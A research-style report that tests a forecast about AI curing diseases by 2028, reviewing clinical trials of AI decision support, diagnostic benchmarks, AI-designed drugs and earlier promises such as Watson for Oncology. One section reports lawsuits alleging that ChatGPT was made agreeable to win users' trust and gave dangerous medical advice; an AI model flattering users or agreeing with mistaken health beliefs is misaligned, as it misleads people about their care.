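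*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers worked for Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result, but they reported this inconclusive finding along with the drop in errors.

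Perhaps fewer errors didn't lead to clearly healthier patients because most of the errors did little harm. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevents one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together with the percentages, this implies that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. Yet fewer than one patient in 20 reported not feeling better. Many people come to these clinics with infections that clear up on their own, even if the clinician prescribes an antibiotic they don't need.

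A randomised trial followed at the same network. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) says the trial was published on 26 June and describes it as one of the first of its kind. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed more urgent care, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

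Those raw figures slightly favor care without the AI, but the trial's main estimate favors the AI. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. A raw comparison can mislead if some clinics have sicker patients. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not prove a benefit.

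The tool did improve the officers' work. Reviewers more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate, and patients' antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per visit, while running the model cost four cents. A panel of doctors checked 1,000 of the red warnings and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed only a fifth of the warnings and ignored nearly a quarter, so there may be more to gain from getting clinicians to act on good advice than from improving the advice. OpenAI's own account of the work with Penda also describes a gap between what models can do and how people use them.

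One case from the clinics seems much more impressive than the trial's result. In July, Michigan Public (2026) described a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited the tool. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a few such children among thousands of patients would hardly change the overall failure rate, even if the tool saved their lives. For the same reason, the trial could have missed rare but serious harms. It recorded 14 deaths or hospital stays in the AI group and 17 in the other, too few to compare.

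AI Consult is therefore at stage four, in use with real patients but without proof that it improves their outcomes. GPT-4o was an old model when the trial was published, and current models would probably give better advice, but it is harder to predict whether officers would follow it more often.

### Diagnosing cases on paper

Current models do much better on simulated patients. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that the system worked best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger models rather than from what Microsoft built around them.

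MAI-DxO makes a model act as a panel of doctors that suggests diagnoses, debates them and decides what to ask next. Each case begins with a short summary. A second model holds the rest of the patient's file and reveals a finding only if the panel asks the right question or orders the right test. This is more realistic than an exam question that supplies all the relevant facts, because doctors often make mistakes by failing to ask the right question.

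According to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors correctly diagnosed 22% unaided and 36% when they could use textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

The comparison on the journal cases put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would give such a patient to specialists or a team. Journals also choose unusual cases, which favors a system that readily proposes rare diseases. In an ordinary clinic, that tendency would lead to many unnecessary tests. The large gap on emergency cases suggests that the system's advantage isn't limited to medical puzzles. But a simulated patient doesn't forget symptoms or describe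 them badly. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare, so the result is at stage one.

An earlier study came closer to real care. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. One experiment used the records of 76 real emergency patients at three moments, from arrival to admission. The model matched the doctors and often did better, but the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's answers did not affect their care. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to use such models as an aid until researchers have tested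 them on new patients.

Microsoft intends to do that at Beth Israel Deaconess. 박 reports that the study has begun, while EconoTimes described it as planned. The study could matter a great deal for Brockman's forecast, but only if it compares patients' outcomes with and without the system. If it measures only whether the diagnoses are right, MAI-DxO will reach stage four but go no further.

### Rare diseases

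AI ought to have its biggest advantage in cases like that of Brockman's wife. A family doctor may never meet a patient with a particular rare disease, but a large model has probably read about most rare diseases. MAI-DxO's result on the journal's unusual cases supports this. A laboratory can also confirm the diagnosis for many genetic diseases, so a wrong suggestion from the model need not lead to a wrong treatment.

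False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a disease affects one person in 2,000, and a tool detects 90% of those who have it but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, 50 have the disease and the tool finds 45 of them, but it also flags about 1,000 who don't have it. Fewer than one in 20 of the people it sends for a genetic test would have the disease. If a chatbot did this for millions of users, waiting lists at genetics clinics would grow, and some patients with the disease might wait longer than before. A test on published cases can't reveal this problem, because those cases include only people who were ill.

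A correct diagnosis doesn't always improve health either, because most rare genetic diseases have no approved treatment. It still ends a miserable search, spares the patient useless treatments and lets relatives find out whether they are at risk. A study in which AI shortened that search from five years to one would be a fine achievement and meet the lenient reading of the forecast. The middle reading would also require the patients to live longer or feel better. The best place to look for that is among rare diseases with a good treatment that works only if doctors start it early.

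### Wrong advice

Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, three weeks before Brockman's forecast. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they accuse it of breaking state consumer protection laws and complain of dangerous medical advice, among other things. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) describes the suits as part of a wider effort by states that began with social media companies. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards.

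No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Even if the states win, they won't have shown that ChatGPT harms more people than it helps, because a court can punish a company for deceiving its customers without weighing the harm against the benefits. But the complaint about agreeableness deserves attention, because a man who tells a chatbot that his chest pain is only heartburn may need it to disagree with him.

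A randomised study by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, provides better evidence on whether chatbots help the public. The researchers gave people written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek care. Those who used a chatbot were no better at choosing where to seek care than those who used whatever source they liked, and they named a relevant condition less often, in at most 34.5% of cases against about 47%. The models did well when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, so the trouble arose in the conversation, where people left out important details or didn't take up the right answer when the chatbot offered it.

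Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses this and other recent research in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. He concludes that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care. Bean's study supports him on diagnosis, where people did better with their usual sources than with chatbots. It gives patients no reason to prefer a chatbot when deciding where to seek care, but no strong reason to avoid one either. The study also undermines any claim about the health of the 300 million that rests on a model's exam scores. But it used older models, and a newer one that asked good follow-up questions might do better.

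### What one patient's recovery can prove

Sid Sijbrandij's bone cancer case is the most dramatic example OpenAI has presented of AI helping a patient. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a company researcher with the same disease says that it affects fewer than 1,000 Americans a year and that patients usually survive only months if it returns. Sijbrandij's cancer returned after surgery, radiation and harsh chemotherapy.

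Sijbrandij left his job and began collecting data on the tumour. Sequencing individual cells showed that it had high levels of a protein called FAP. He found a doctor in Germany with an experimental drug that carries radioactive material to FAP. After two treatments, 60% of the tumour was dead and it had shrunk by 20%. It had also separated from the membrane around his spinal cord, which allowed surgeons to remove it.

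A single case can prove that something is possible. Tumours like this one don't normally die and shrink by themselves, so the treatments he received almost certainly had some effect. His case also shows that a determined patient can get unusual treatments quickly. A personalised vaccine took six months from the start of the project to the first injection.

It's much harder to tell which treatment worked. Besides the radioactive drug, he had several therapies to stimulate his immune system. He suspects that the drug let immune cells into the tumour, but says he isn't certain. If he is right, the drug might fail in another patient without the immune therapies. He also thinks he may have been lucky, which can't be ruled out from one case. His talk at the OpenAI Forum also can't show how often similar treatment fails, because patients who died after trying it aren't there to speak.

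The AI's role is even less clear. When Sijbrandij explains how he found the German treatment, he credits the sequencing and doesn't mention AI. His colleague Jacob Stern used ChatGPT to read up on unfamiliar fields, plan the vaccine and analyse data. In one example, AI agents took 30 minutes and about $20 to check some 600,000 of Sijbrandij's cells for signs of a blood disorder. Stern says he doesn't trust such output as it stands, but that it prepares him to talk to experts. Using AI probably saved weeks at a time when delays mattered, though nobody can say how Sijbrandij would have done without it.

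The team's work on a protein called B7H3 shows why an AI's suggestion needs checking. ChatGPT picked B7H3 out of the tumour data, and the team later chose it as the target for a cell therapy, which they are keeping in reserve. Then a scan in Beijing showed that B7H3 was also abundant in Sijbrandij's liver, which the therapy might have destroyed. The scientist making the therapy redesigned it so that the cells would attack only where both B7H3 and FAP were present.

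Sijbrandij objects to waiting for randomised trials. He says they cost about $100 million each and can't test every combination of medicines. His objection is reasonable for a dying patient with a very rare cancer. But researchers could follow every patient who takes this approach, including those who die, and compare them with similar patients who don't. Data from a few dozen patients could show whether they live much longer than expected, though without random assignment this evidence would not meet the middle reading of the forecast.

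### A trial that could settle the question by May 2028

The Nairobi trial is a good guide to how large and long a decisive trial would need to be. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but their adjusted estimate was a fall of about half a percentage point. By the same method, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to confirm a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients, and enrolling them at the Nairobi trial's pace would take nearly two and a half years.

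A study would produce results sooner if it followed patients who often get worse, such as people who have just left hospital with heart failure. Many of them die or return within weeks, and doctors often prescribe effective medicines too late or at too low a dose. The STRONG-HF trial showed in 2022 that raising these medicines to full doses quickly, with frequent check-ups, cut the share of patients who died or were readmitted for heart failure within six months from 23% to 15%. If AI could get more doctors to do something similar, the benefit should be large enough to measure.

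A suitable trial would have these features.

| Feature | Choice |
|---|---|
| Patients | 12,000 adults leaving hospital with heart failure, about 100 at each of 120 hospitals |
| AI group | At 60 hospitals chosen at random, a model reviews each patient's records at discharge and every week afterwards, and suggests changes to approved medicines |
| Comparison group | The other 60 hospitals give their usual care |
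| Main outcome | Death or an unplanned hospital stay within 90 days |
| Harms | Kidney failure, fainting and dangerous potassium levels |

The number of patients needed depends on how common the outcome is. If 30% of patients in the comparison group die or return to hospital within 90 days, 12,000 patients would give the trial a better than 90% chance of detecting a fall to 26%. The trial would need less than half as many if it randomly assigned individual patients instead of whole hospitals, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. But assigning whole hospitals keeps the same doctors from treating both groups, which matters because they might apply what they learned from the AI to all their patients.

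Patients and doctors in the comparison group could still use ChatGPT, as many already do. The trial would therefore measure what the review adds to that use, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy the review. The main outcome should come from hospital and death records, so that nobody has to judge whether a visit went well. OpenAI could supply the model, but independent researchers should run the trial and register the outcome before they start.

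If the hospitals enrolled patients from May to October 2027, the last follow-up would end in late January 2028. With two months to collect and analyse the records, a preprint could appear in early April, a month before the deadline. That schedule leaves less than six months from Brockman's remark to obtain approvals and connect the software, which is ambitious but possible with a product that already works with Epic. The last patient could enrol as late as early December 2027. If public trial registries list no large trial by summer 2027 with a health outcome due before May 2028, this route probably won't fulfil the forecast in time.

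A clear success would meet the middle reading of the forecast. Because of the trial's size, a result near zero would rule out a benefit of more than about two and a half percentage points in these patients, but it would not settle whether AI helps with other diseases. Agweyu and colleagues note that no single outcome captures the value of a tool that may help a little with hundreds of conditions.

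### Would it count as curing?

Success in the heart failure trial would count as a large impact on health. By the trial's own figures, 240 fewer people in the AI group would die or return to hospital within 90 days. But those 240 people would still have heart failure and need their medicines, so the result would not count as the "curing of diseases". Most of what better diagnosis can do for people with chronic illness also falls short of a cure.

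Some existing treatments do cure diseases, however, and AI could bring them to more people. Many people with hepatitis C don't know they have it, so they never get the tablets that could cure them. Suppose half of a large group of clinics used a model to search patients' records for signs of risk and invite those at risk for a test. If those clinics cured twice as many people as the rest, AI would have contributed to curing a disease without anyone inventing a new cure. Even with two or three months of tablets and the 12-week wait to confirm a cure, such a trial could also finish by May 2028.

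The forecast would still be false on the strict reading, which requires regulators to approve a new cure or a new use for an old one. People who heard Brockman talk about "having cures for diseases" probably imagined new cures too, and some would feel cheated if the advance were a better way of finding patients for tablets that went on sale in the 2010s. But he spoke of strides in curing diseases, and the patients whose treatment worked would have been cured of hepatitis.

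## Medicines from other developers, and how much they owe to AI

If AI from any developer counts, the forecast may well come true through a medicine that was in development years before Brockman spoke. The Japanese company Takeda expects a US approval decision on a psoriasis pill in March 2027, and several other companies have medicines in Phase 3. People call many of these medicines "AI drugs", which can mean that software picked the target or only that chemists ran some calculations. Before using any of them to score the forecast, judges need a test for whether AI deserves the credit.

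### Four questions about credit

The judges should first establish whether AI chose the target, designed the molecule, found a new use for an existing medicine, or helped to run the trial. Choosing the target can matter most. A medicine should not count if AI only sped up patient recruitment or paperwork.

They should then ask how the software worked. A machine-learning program finds patterns in many examples, such as thousands of compounds with measured effects, and uses those patterns to predict what a new compound will do. A physics-based simulation uses the forces between atoms to calculate how a molecule will fit against a protein. Chemists have used such simulations for decades, mostly without calling them AI. Brockman based his optimism on models that learn, so a medicine designed with simulation alone fits his forecast poorly. Many companies combine the two methods, and the judges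 then have to work out which one the design depended on.

Nobody can rerun the research to see what people would have found without AI, but rival medicines give a good idea. If another company had already developed a medicine for the same target by ordinary means, AI deserves credit at most for the new medicine's improvements over the older one.

The last question is who besides the developer has documented AI's role. A company that sells its AI has a reason to exaggerate that role, and a company that bought the compound may not care how the inventors found it. A peer-reviewed paper is better evidence than a press release, though reviewers can't see how the work went from day to day. The best evidence is a public record made before anyone knew whether the medicine would work.

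Under the middle reading, a medicine should pass if machine learning chose the target, shaped the molecule or found the new use, and if a published account lets an outside specialist check this. It should still pass if people would probably have found it without AI, since somebody would have made most discoveries eventually, but the judges should then give AI less credit in their written reasons.

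### Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis

Zasocitinib is a drug for psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system makes skin cells multiply too fast, leaving itchy, scaly patches. It blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on some of the signals that cause the inflammation. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics designed zasocitinib with software from Schrödinger, which specialises in simulating molecules. Takeda bought the drug in 2023 for $4 billion up front.

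Zasocitinib was effective in two Phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 participants (Takeda, 2026). After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 30% on apremilast, an older pill, and 11% to 13% on placebo. Serious medical problems of any cause were also more common with zasocitinib, at 3.0%, compared with 1.5% with apremilast and under 1% with placebo. The FDA will want an explanation for this difference.

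A third trial compared zasocitinib with its closest rival, Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib, which blocks the same protein, TYK2. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, the trial's lead investigator, Stein Gold (2026), says that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib. She points to two differences between the drugs. Zasocitinib is over a million times more selective for TYK2 than for related proteins, compared with about 87 times for deucravacitinib. It also blocks one of the main inflammatory signals for a full day, compared with just under five hours for the older drug.

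The FDA should finish its priority review of the application in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The application probably has a better chance of approval than most because it has three successful Phase 3 trials behind it. European regulators are also reviewing it. Takeda is running Phase 3 trials in psoriatic arthritis, a related joint disease, and a positive result there before May 2028 would be a second new benefit.

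AI's part is much less certain. Schrödinger's software helped chemists design the molecule, but it did not choose the target. Geneticists had already linked TYK2 to autoimmune disease, and deucravacitinib, another drug that targets it, has been on sale since 2022. When chemists consider replacing one piece of a compound, the software can calculate how the change will affect the strength of binding, so they can compare many ideas on a computer and make only the best. Silvana Leit and colleagues credit these physics-based calculations in their 2023 paper on the discovery, and Takeda doesn't mention AI in its account of the Phase 3 trials.

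The comparison with deucravacitinib puts an upper limit on the software's contribution. Zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of about 23 more patients in every hundred than deucravacitinib did. Without Nimbus, many of the other patients could still have had deucravacitinib. The extra 23 are not all due to the software, because Nimbus also had skilled chemists.

Zasocitinib fails this test because it was shaped mainly by simulation. A judge who counts any advanced computation as AI could reasonably disagree, and many headlines in March 2027 will probably call it the first AI drug. The judges should settle on a definition of AI before the FDA decides, because afterwards everyone will know which definition makes Brockman right.

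### Relay's two cancer drugs

If zasocitinib counts, so should lirafugratinib, which the FDA approved six weeks before Brockman's remark. It treats a type of bile duct cancer in which a faulty gene keeps the protein FGFR2 switched on. Relay Therapeutics designed it using long simulations of how proteins move. FGFR2 looks almost identical to its relative FGFR1 in a still image, but the simulations showed that one loop moves differently in the two proteins. Relay's chemists used this difference to make a drug that has little effect on FGFR1 and so avoids some of the side effects of older drugs.

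The FDA (2026) announced the approval of lirafugratinib on 23 September. Kariyawasam-Chavez (2026), in *FDA Approves Lirafugratinib for Previously Treated FGFR2-Altered Cholangiocarcinoma*, reports that tumours shrank in 46% of the 116 patients in the trial behind the approval. Among the patients who responded, the median time before the cancer began to grow again was 11.8 months, according to 전 (2026) in *HLB, FDA 문턱 넘었다⋯담관암 신약 '리픽투' 첫 허가*. The Korean company HLB, whose American subsidiary Elevar acquired the drug in 2024, planned to start selling it in the United States by the end of 2026. On the day of Brockman's remark, OncLive's *Lirafugratinib Added to NCCN Guidelines for Previously Treated FGFR2-Rearranged CCA* (2026) reported that a leading set of American treatment guidelines listed the drug as a preferred option.

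But lirafugratinib can't make the forecast true. Its first approval came too early, and OncLive's *FDA Approves Lirafugratinib for Pretreated, Locally Advanced or Metastatic Cholangiocarcinoma* (2026) notes that the trial had a single arm, so every patient took the drug and there was no comparison group, which the middle reading requires. Targeted Oncology adds that two similar drugs, pemigatinib and futibatinib, were already approved and that no randomised trial has compared them with lirafugratinib, so it is hard to say how much patients gained from the simulations. OncLive's *European Approval Is Sought for Lirafugratinib in FGFR2-Altered Metastatic Cholangiocarcinoma* (2026) reports that Elevar applied for European approval in September. A decision will probably come in the second half of 2027, and the same objections will apply.

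Relay's other drug, zovegalisib, still has a chance. It is for a common kind of advanced breast cancer in which a mutation makes the protein PI3Kα overactive. Older drugs also block the normal protein, which the body needs to control blood sugar, so patients often have to stop taking them or lower the dose. Relay designed zovegalisib to act mainly on the mutated forms.

The early results are encouraging. In a trial Relay reported in 2025, patients who took zovegalisib with a standard hormone drug went a median of about ten months before their cancer grew. That trial had no comparison group either. In March, Relay Therapeutics (2026) presented further results at the dose it had chosen for Phase 3. The same mutation causes some vascular anomalies, which are malformed blood or lymph vessels. *Relay's zovegalisib hits in phase II vascular anomalies trial* (Carey, 2026) reports that the malformations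 shrank enough to count as a response in 60% of patients.

The Phase 3 breast cancer trial began in 2025 and compares zovegalisib with capivasertib, a drug that doctors already use. Such a trial ends when enough patients' cancers have grown, so its end date is hard to predict. If Relay enrolled patients at the industry's average pace, enrolment would finish around the end of 2026. Half of the patients on zovegalisib would then see their cancer grow within about ten months, and patients on capivasertib probably sooner. A result by May 2028 is therefore possible. Although delay in tumour growth is measured from scans, the FDA accepts it for breast cancer, so it would satisfy the middle reading. Relay Therapeutics (2026) plans to start a second Phase 3 trial in early 2027, with patients at an earlier point in treatment, but its results will almost certainly come too late.

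AI's contribution to zovegalisib is hard to judge, much as it is with zasocitinib. Relay Therapeutics (2025) describes its platform as a mix of "computational and experimental approaches", and the central discoveries came from simulations and laboratory images of the protein. Relay also uses machine learning to search for starting compounds, and the drug could pass if the company published evidence that machine learning was decisive. But PI3Kα was already a well-known target, and in 2025 Eli Lilly bought a rival drug that also acts mainly on the mutated forms, so patients would probably have got something similar before long.

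### Rentosertib, the clearest case of AI discovery

Insilico's software found both a target and a molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in about 18 months. Existing medicines for the disease slow the lung scarring but don't reverse it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that machine learning identified the protein TNIK as the target and that a second program then generated compounds to block it.

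*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains how the design worked. Once scientists knew the shape of the site on TNIK where a drug could attach, the software generated molecules that could bond there and fill a deep pocket beside it. Researchers had studied TNIK before, mostly in bowel cancer, but no rival had a TNIK drug for lung fibrosis in trials. Without the software, this medicine would probably not exist yet.

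The documentation is good but comes mainly from Insilico, which published the discovery and the Phase 2 results in leading peer-reviewed journals. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the 18 months, and an estimated cost of about $150,000, are the company's own figures. That matters more for claims about speed than for attribution, because nobody has offered a different account of the drug's origin. Rentosertib passes the test more easily than any other medicine here.

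It is less clear whether the drug works. In a Phase 2 trial in China, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath, a standard measure of the disease. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* gives an average rise of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and an average fall of 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The rise is remarkable because the disease normally gets worse.

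But there were only 18 patients on the highest dose and 17 on placebo. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions* calls the improvement statistically significant, while Zuojun Xu, who leads the next trial, speaks only of a "trend" in remarks that Drug Target Review published. The trial's confidence intervals explain the difference. The interval for the rise in the high-dose group runs from about 11 to 186 millilitres, which excludes zero. The comparison that matters is with placebo, and by the usual approximation that interval runs from about 11 millilitres in favour of placebo to 248 in favour of the drug, so chance could just about explain the gap. Also, the trial's main measure was safety, and some patients had liver problems or diarrhoea. Rentosertib therefore remains at stage four.

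Insilico has begun a Phase 3 trial that will give 320 patients in China either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. If analysis takes two months, the last patient would have to enrol by about early March 2027 for the result to arrive before the forecast window closes. If the trial opened in the middle of 2026 and enrolled at the average pace, it would not finish until the autumn of 2028. A smaller American trial, with 60 patients and 12 weeks of treatment, could report sooner, but its main measure is safety, so even an excellent result would satisfy only the lenient reading of the forecast. Rentosertib has the best claim to be an AI discovery, but it will probably arrive too late to decide the forecast.

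### GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma

GB-0895, the antibody whose Phase 1 trial caused the dispute on Manifold, has a better chance of finishing in time. It blocks TSLP, a protein that the airway lining releases early in an asthma attack. Generate:Biomedicines used machine learning to redesign an antibody to bind tightly and last a long time in the body.

Generate:Biomedicines reported that in Phase 1, half of the drug was still in the blood after about 89 days. At that rate, about a quarter remains after six months, which is why the company hopes patients will need only two injections a year. Several markers of inflammation also stayed low for at least six months. These are good signs, but the trial had only 96 participants, according to the company's Phase 3 announcement, and did not test whether the drug prevents asthma attacks.

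Two Phase 3 trials will answer that, with about 1,600 patients in total, each treated for a year. Fineline Cube's *Generate GB-0895 Asthma Phase III Trials to Enroll 1,600 Patients* puts the first results in the second half of 2027. The American Lung Association's *A Study to Investigate GB-0895 Adjunctive Therapy in Adults and Adolescents* says one of the trials runs from January 2026 to January 2029. These dates can both be right, because a drug that lasts this long takes over a year to leave the body, and researchers may keep checking patients' safety well after they have the main result.

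Still, late 2027 looks optimistic because the company would have to enrol nearly all the patients within a year. If enrolment took the average 16.3 months, the last patient would start treatment in late May 2027. That patient would finish a year later, about three weeks after the window closes, so a modest delay could make the forecast false.

AI did not choose GB-0895's target, TSLP. Tezepelumab, an antibody prescribed since around the start of 2022, had already shown that blocking TSLP prevents asthma attacks. This makes GB-0895 more likely than most drugs to succeed in Phase 3, but it also limits how much of that success could be attributed to AI. Patients inject tezepelumab every four weeks, so GB-0895's main advantage would be 11 fewer injections a year. Even that may not have needed AI, since GSK's depemokimab, which acts on a different protein, also treats severe asthma with two injections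 a year. The FDA approved depemokimab in December 2025.

GB-0895 should nevertheless pass the test if the trials succeed, because machine learning shaped the molecule. Its role is poorly documented, though, since the account of how the antibody was made comes mostly from Generate itself. The company could fix this by publishing the antibody it started from, the changes its models suggested, and the versions' laboratory results.

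### Baricitinib and Covid-19

AI has already helped find a treatment that saved lives within 18 months. In February 2020, Peter Richardson and colleagues at BenevolentAI, a London company, suggested in a letter to *The Lancet* that doctors test baricitinib, an existing arthritis pill from Eli Lilly, against the new coronavirus.

BenevolentAI had built a large database of links between proteins, diseases and drugs, partly by using machine learning to extract them from scientific papers. The team searched it for a way to keep the virus out of lung cells and settled on AAK1, a protein that helps cells take in material from outside. The database contained 378 compounds that block AAK1. Of these, 47 were approved medicines, and six of those blocked it strongly. Some of the six were cancer drugs with severe side effects, but baricitinib could probably block AAK1 at a dose that patients already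 tolerated.

The US National Institutes of Health gave 1,033 hospital patients the antiviral remdesivir with either baricitinib or a placebo, and those on baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days instead of eight. The FDA authorised emergency use in November 2020, nine months after the letter. Lilly's trial missed its main goal of stopping patients from getting worse, but 8% of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, against 13% on placebo. The British RECOVERY trial then tested the drug in 8,156 patients, most of whom were also taking steroids. About 12% died with baricitinib and 14% without it, or roughly one death fewer for every 80 patients treated. The FDA gave full approval in May 2022.

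The dispute is about why baricitinib worked. BenevolentAI was looking for a drug that would stop infection, but most of the benefit probably came from calming the immune system, as it does in arthritis. Doctors knew early in 2020 that an overactive immune response was killing many patients and were already trying other drugs against it. Researchers in Brazil found that tofacitinib, a similar arthritis pill, also helped. So somebody would probably have tested a drug of this family without AI.

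In BenevolentAI's favour, its scientists named baricitinib before any trial had started, and they discussed its effect on inflammation later the same month. The letter put their prediction on public record before the result, which few AI companies can offer, and other organisations ran the trials. Baricitinib therefore passes the test, but AI shares the credit with the people who chose what to search for and picked one drug out of six.

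If Brockman had made his forecast in February 2020, baricitinib would have met the middle reading about eight months before the deadline, but full approval would have come nine months too late.

### The coming decisions

The table shows where each medicine stood in December 2026. The last column assumes that the next result or decision is favourable.

| Medicine and disease | AI's role | Stage of evidence | Date due | Reading satisfied by May 2028 |
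|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Mainly physics-based simulation, to design the molecule | Five | FDA decision in mid-March 2027 | Middle, but only if simulation counts as AI |
| Lirafugratinib, bile duct cancer | Mainly simulation, to design the molecule | Six, without passing stage five | European decision, probably in the second half of 2027 | None |
| Zovegalisib, breast cancer | Mainly simulation, with some machine learning | Four | Phase 3 result possible by May 2028, no firm date | Middle, if Relay shows that machine learning was decisive or if simulation counts |
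| GB-0895, severe asthma | Machine learning, to redesign an antibody | Four | First Phase 3 results in late 2027 at the earliest | Middle, if the results arrive in time and the company documents AI's role |
| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | Machine learning, to choose the target and design the molecule | Four | Phase 3 result probably in late 2028 | Lenient, through the smaller American trial |

None of the five medicines is a cure. Patients with psoriasis have to keep taking zasocitinib, and those with asthma would need GB-0895 for as long as they have symptoms. Lirafugratinib and zovegalisib control advanced cancers for a time. Rentosertib might restore a little lung capacity, which would be a real advance, but nobody has shown that it cures the disease. The strict reading of the forecast would therefore still be false even if all five succeeded.

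Success for these drugs would also be weak evidence about the models that made Brockman optimistic. The designers of zasocitinib, lirafugratinib, rentosertib and zovegalisib had finished their main work before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they used specialised programs from other companies. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, that will be evidence that careful simulation can produce a better pill, but not that a general model that solves mathematics problems can do so. Insilico chose rentosertib's target around 2019, so if the drug fails in Phase 3, Brockman could fairly reply that today's models might have chosen a better one.

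A weaker argument in Brockman's favour is that if older, cruder AI produced useful medicines, newer AI should produce more. GB-0895 or rentosertib would support this better than zasocitinib. But the medicines that current models help to design will mostly reach Phase 3 in the 2030s. A case like baricitinib's could test his reasoning more directly before May 2028, if a current OpenAI model suggests an existing drug for a new disease, somebody publishes the suggestion with a date, and a randomised trial then shows that patients benefit.

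## Earlier promises of AI cures and what became of them

Most well-known promises of AI cures came with a deadline about ten years away, or with none, although TechSpot complained in its report of Brockman's remark that the promise of huge breakthroughs in 12 to 18 months "has been around since ChatGPT launched". Brockman's deadline is unusually short, so people will soon be able to check his forecast.

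AI companies were not the first to promise cures. *Only a Constellation of Stars* (Reid, 2026) describes 55 years in which respected institutions promised to cure all disease. None succeeded, but most made real, if mundane, progress. In 2003, for example, the director of the US National Cancer Institute set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. The goal was not met, though the American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991.

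Famous promises are more useful for seeing where the work stalled than for estimating how often such promises come true, because people remember the spectacular failures and successes and forget the rest.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM built Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program ranked possible treatments. In June 2017 IBM said that by the end of the year the program would cover at least 12 types of cancer, which together made up 80% of the world's cases. IBM more or less kept this promise, reporting in 2018 that the program covered 13 cancers and was used in 230 hospitals.

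But covering a cancer only meant Watson would give advice on it. Most studies measured how often Watson agreed with doctors, and no controlled trial showed that patients lived longer or felt better. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of the advice as unsafe and incorrect. Watson's trainers had relied on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. Another cancer hospital, MD Anderson in Texas, had announced its own Watson project in 2013 as part of a mission to eradicate cancer, then shelved it after spending $62 million. IBM agreed to sell much of its health business in 2022.

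IBM met its deadline but failed at what mattered. A product can reach hundreds of hospitals, which is stage four, without reaching stage five.

### Hinton and the radiologists

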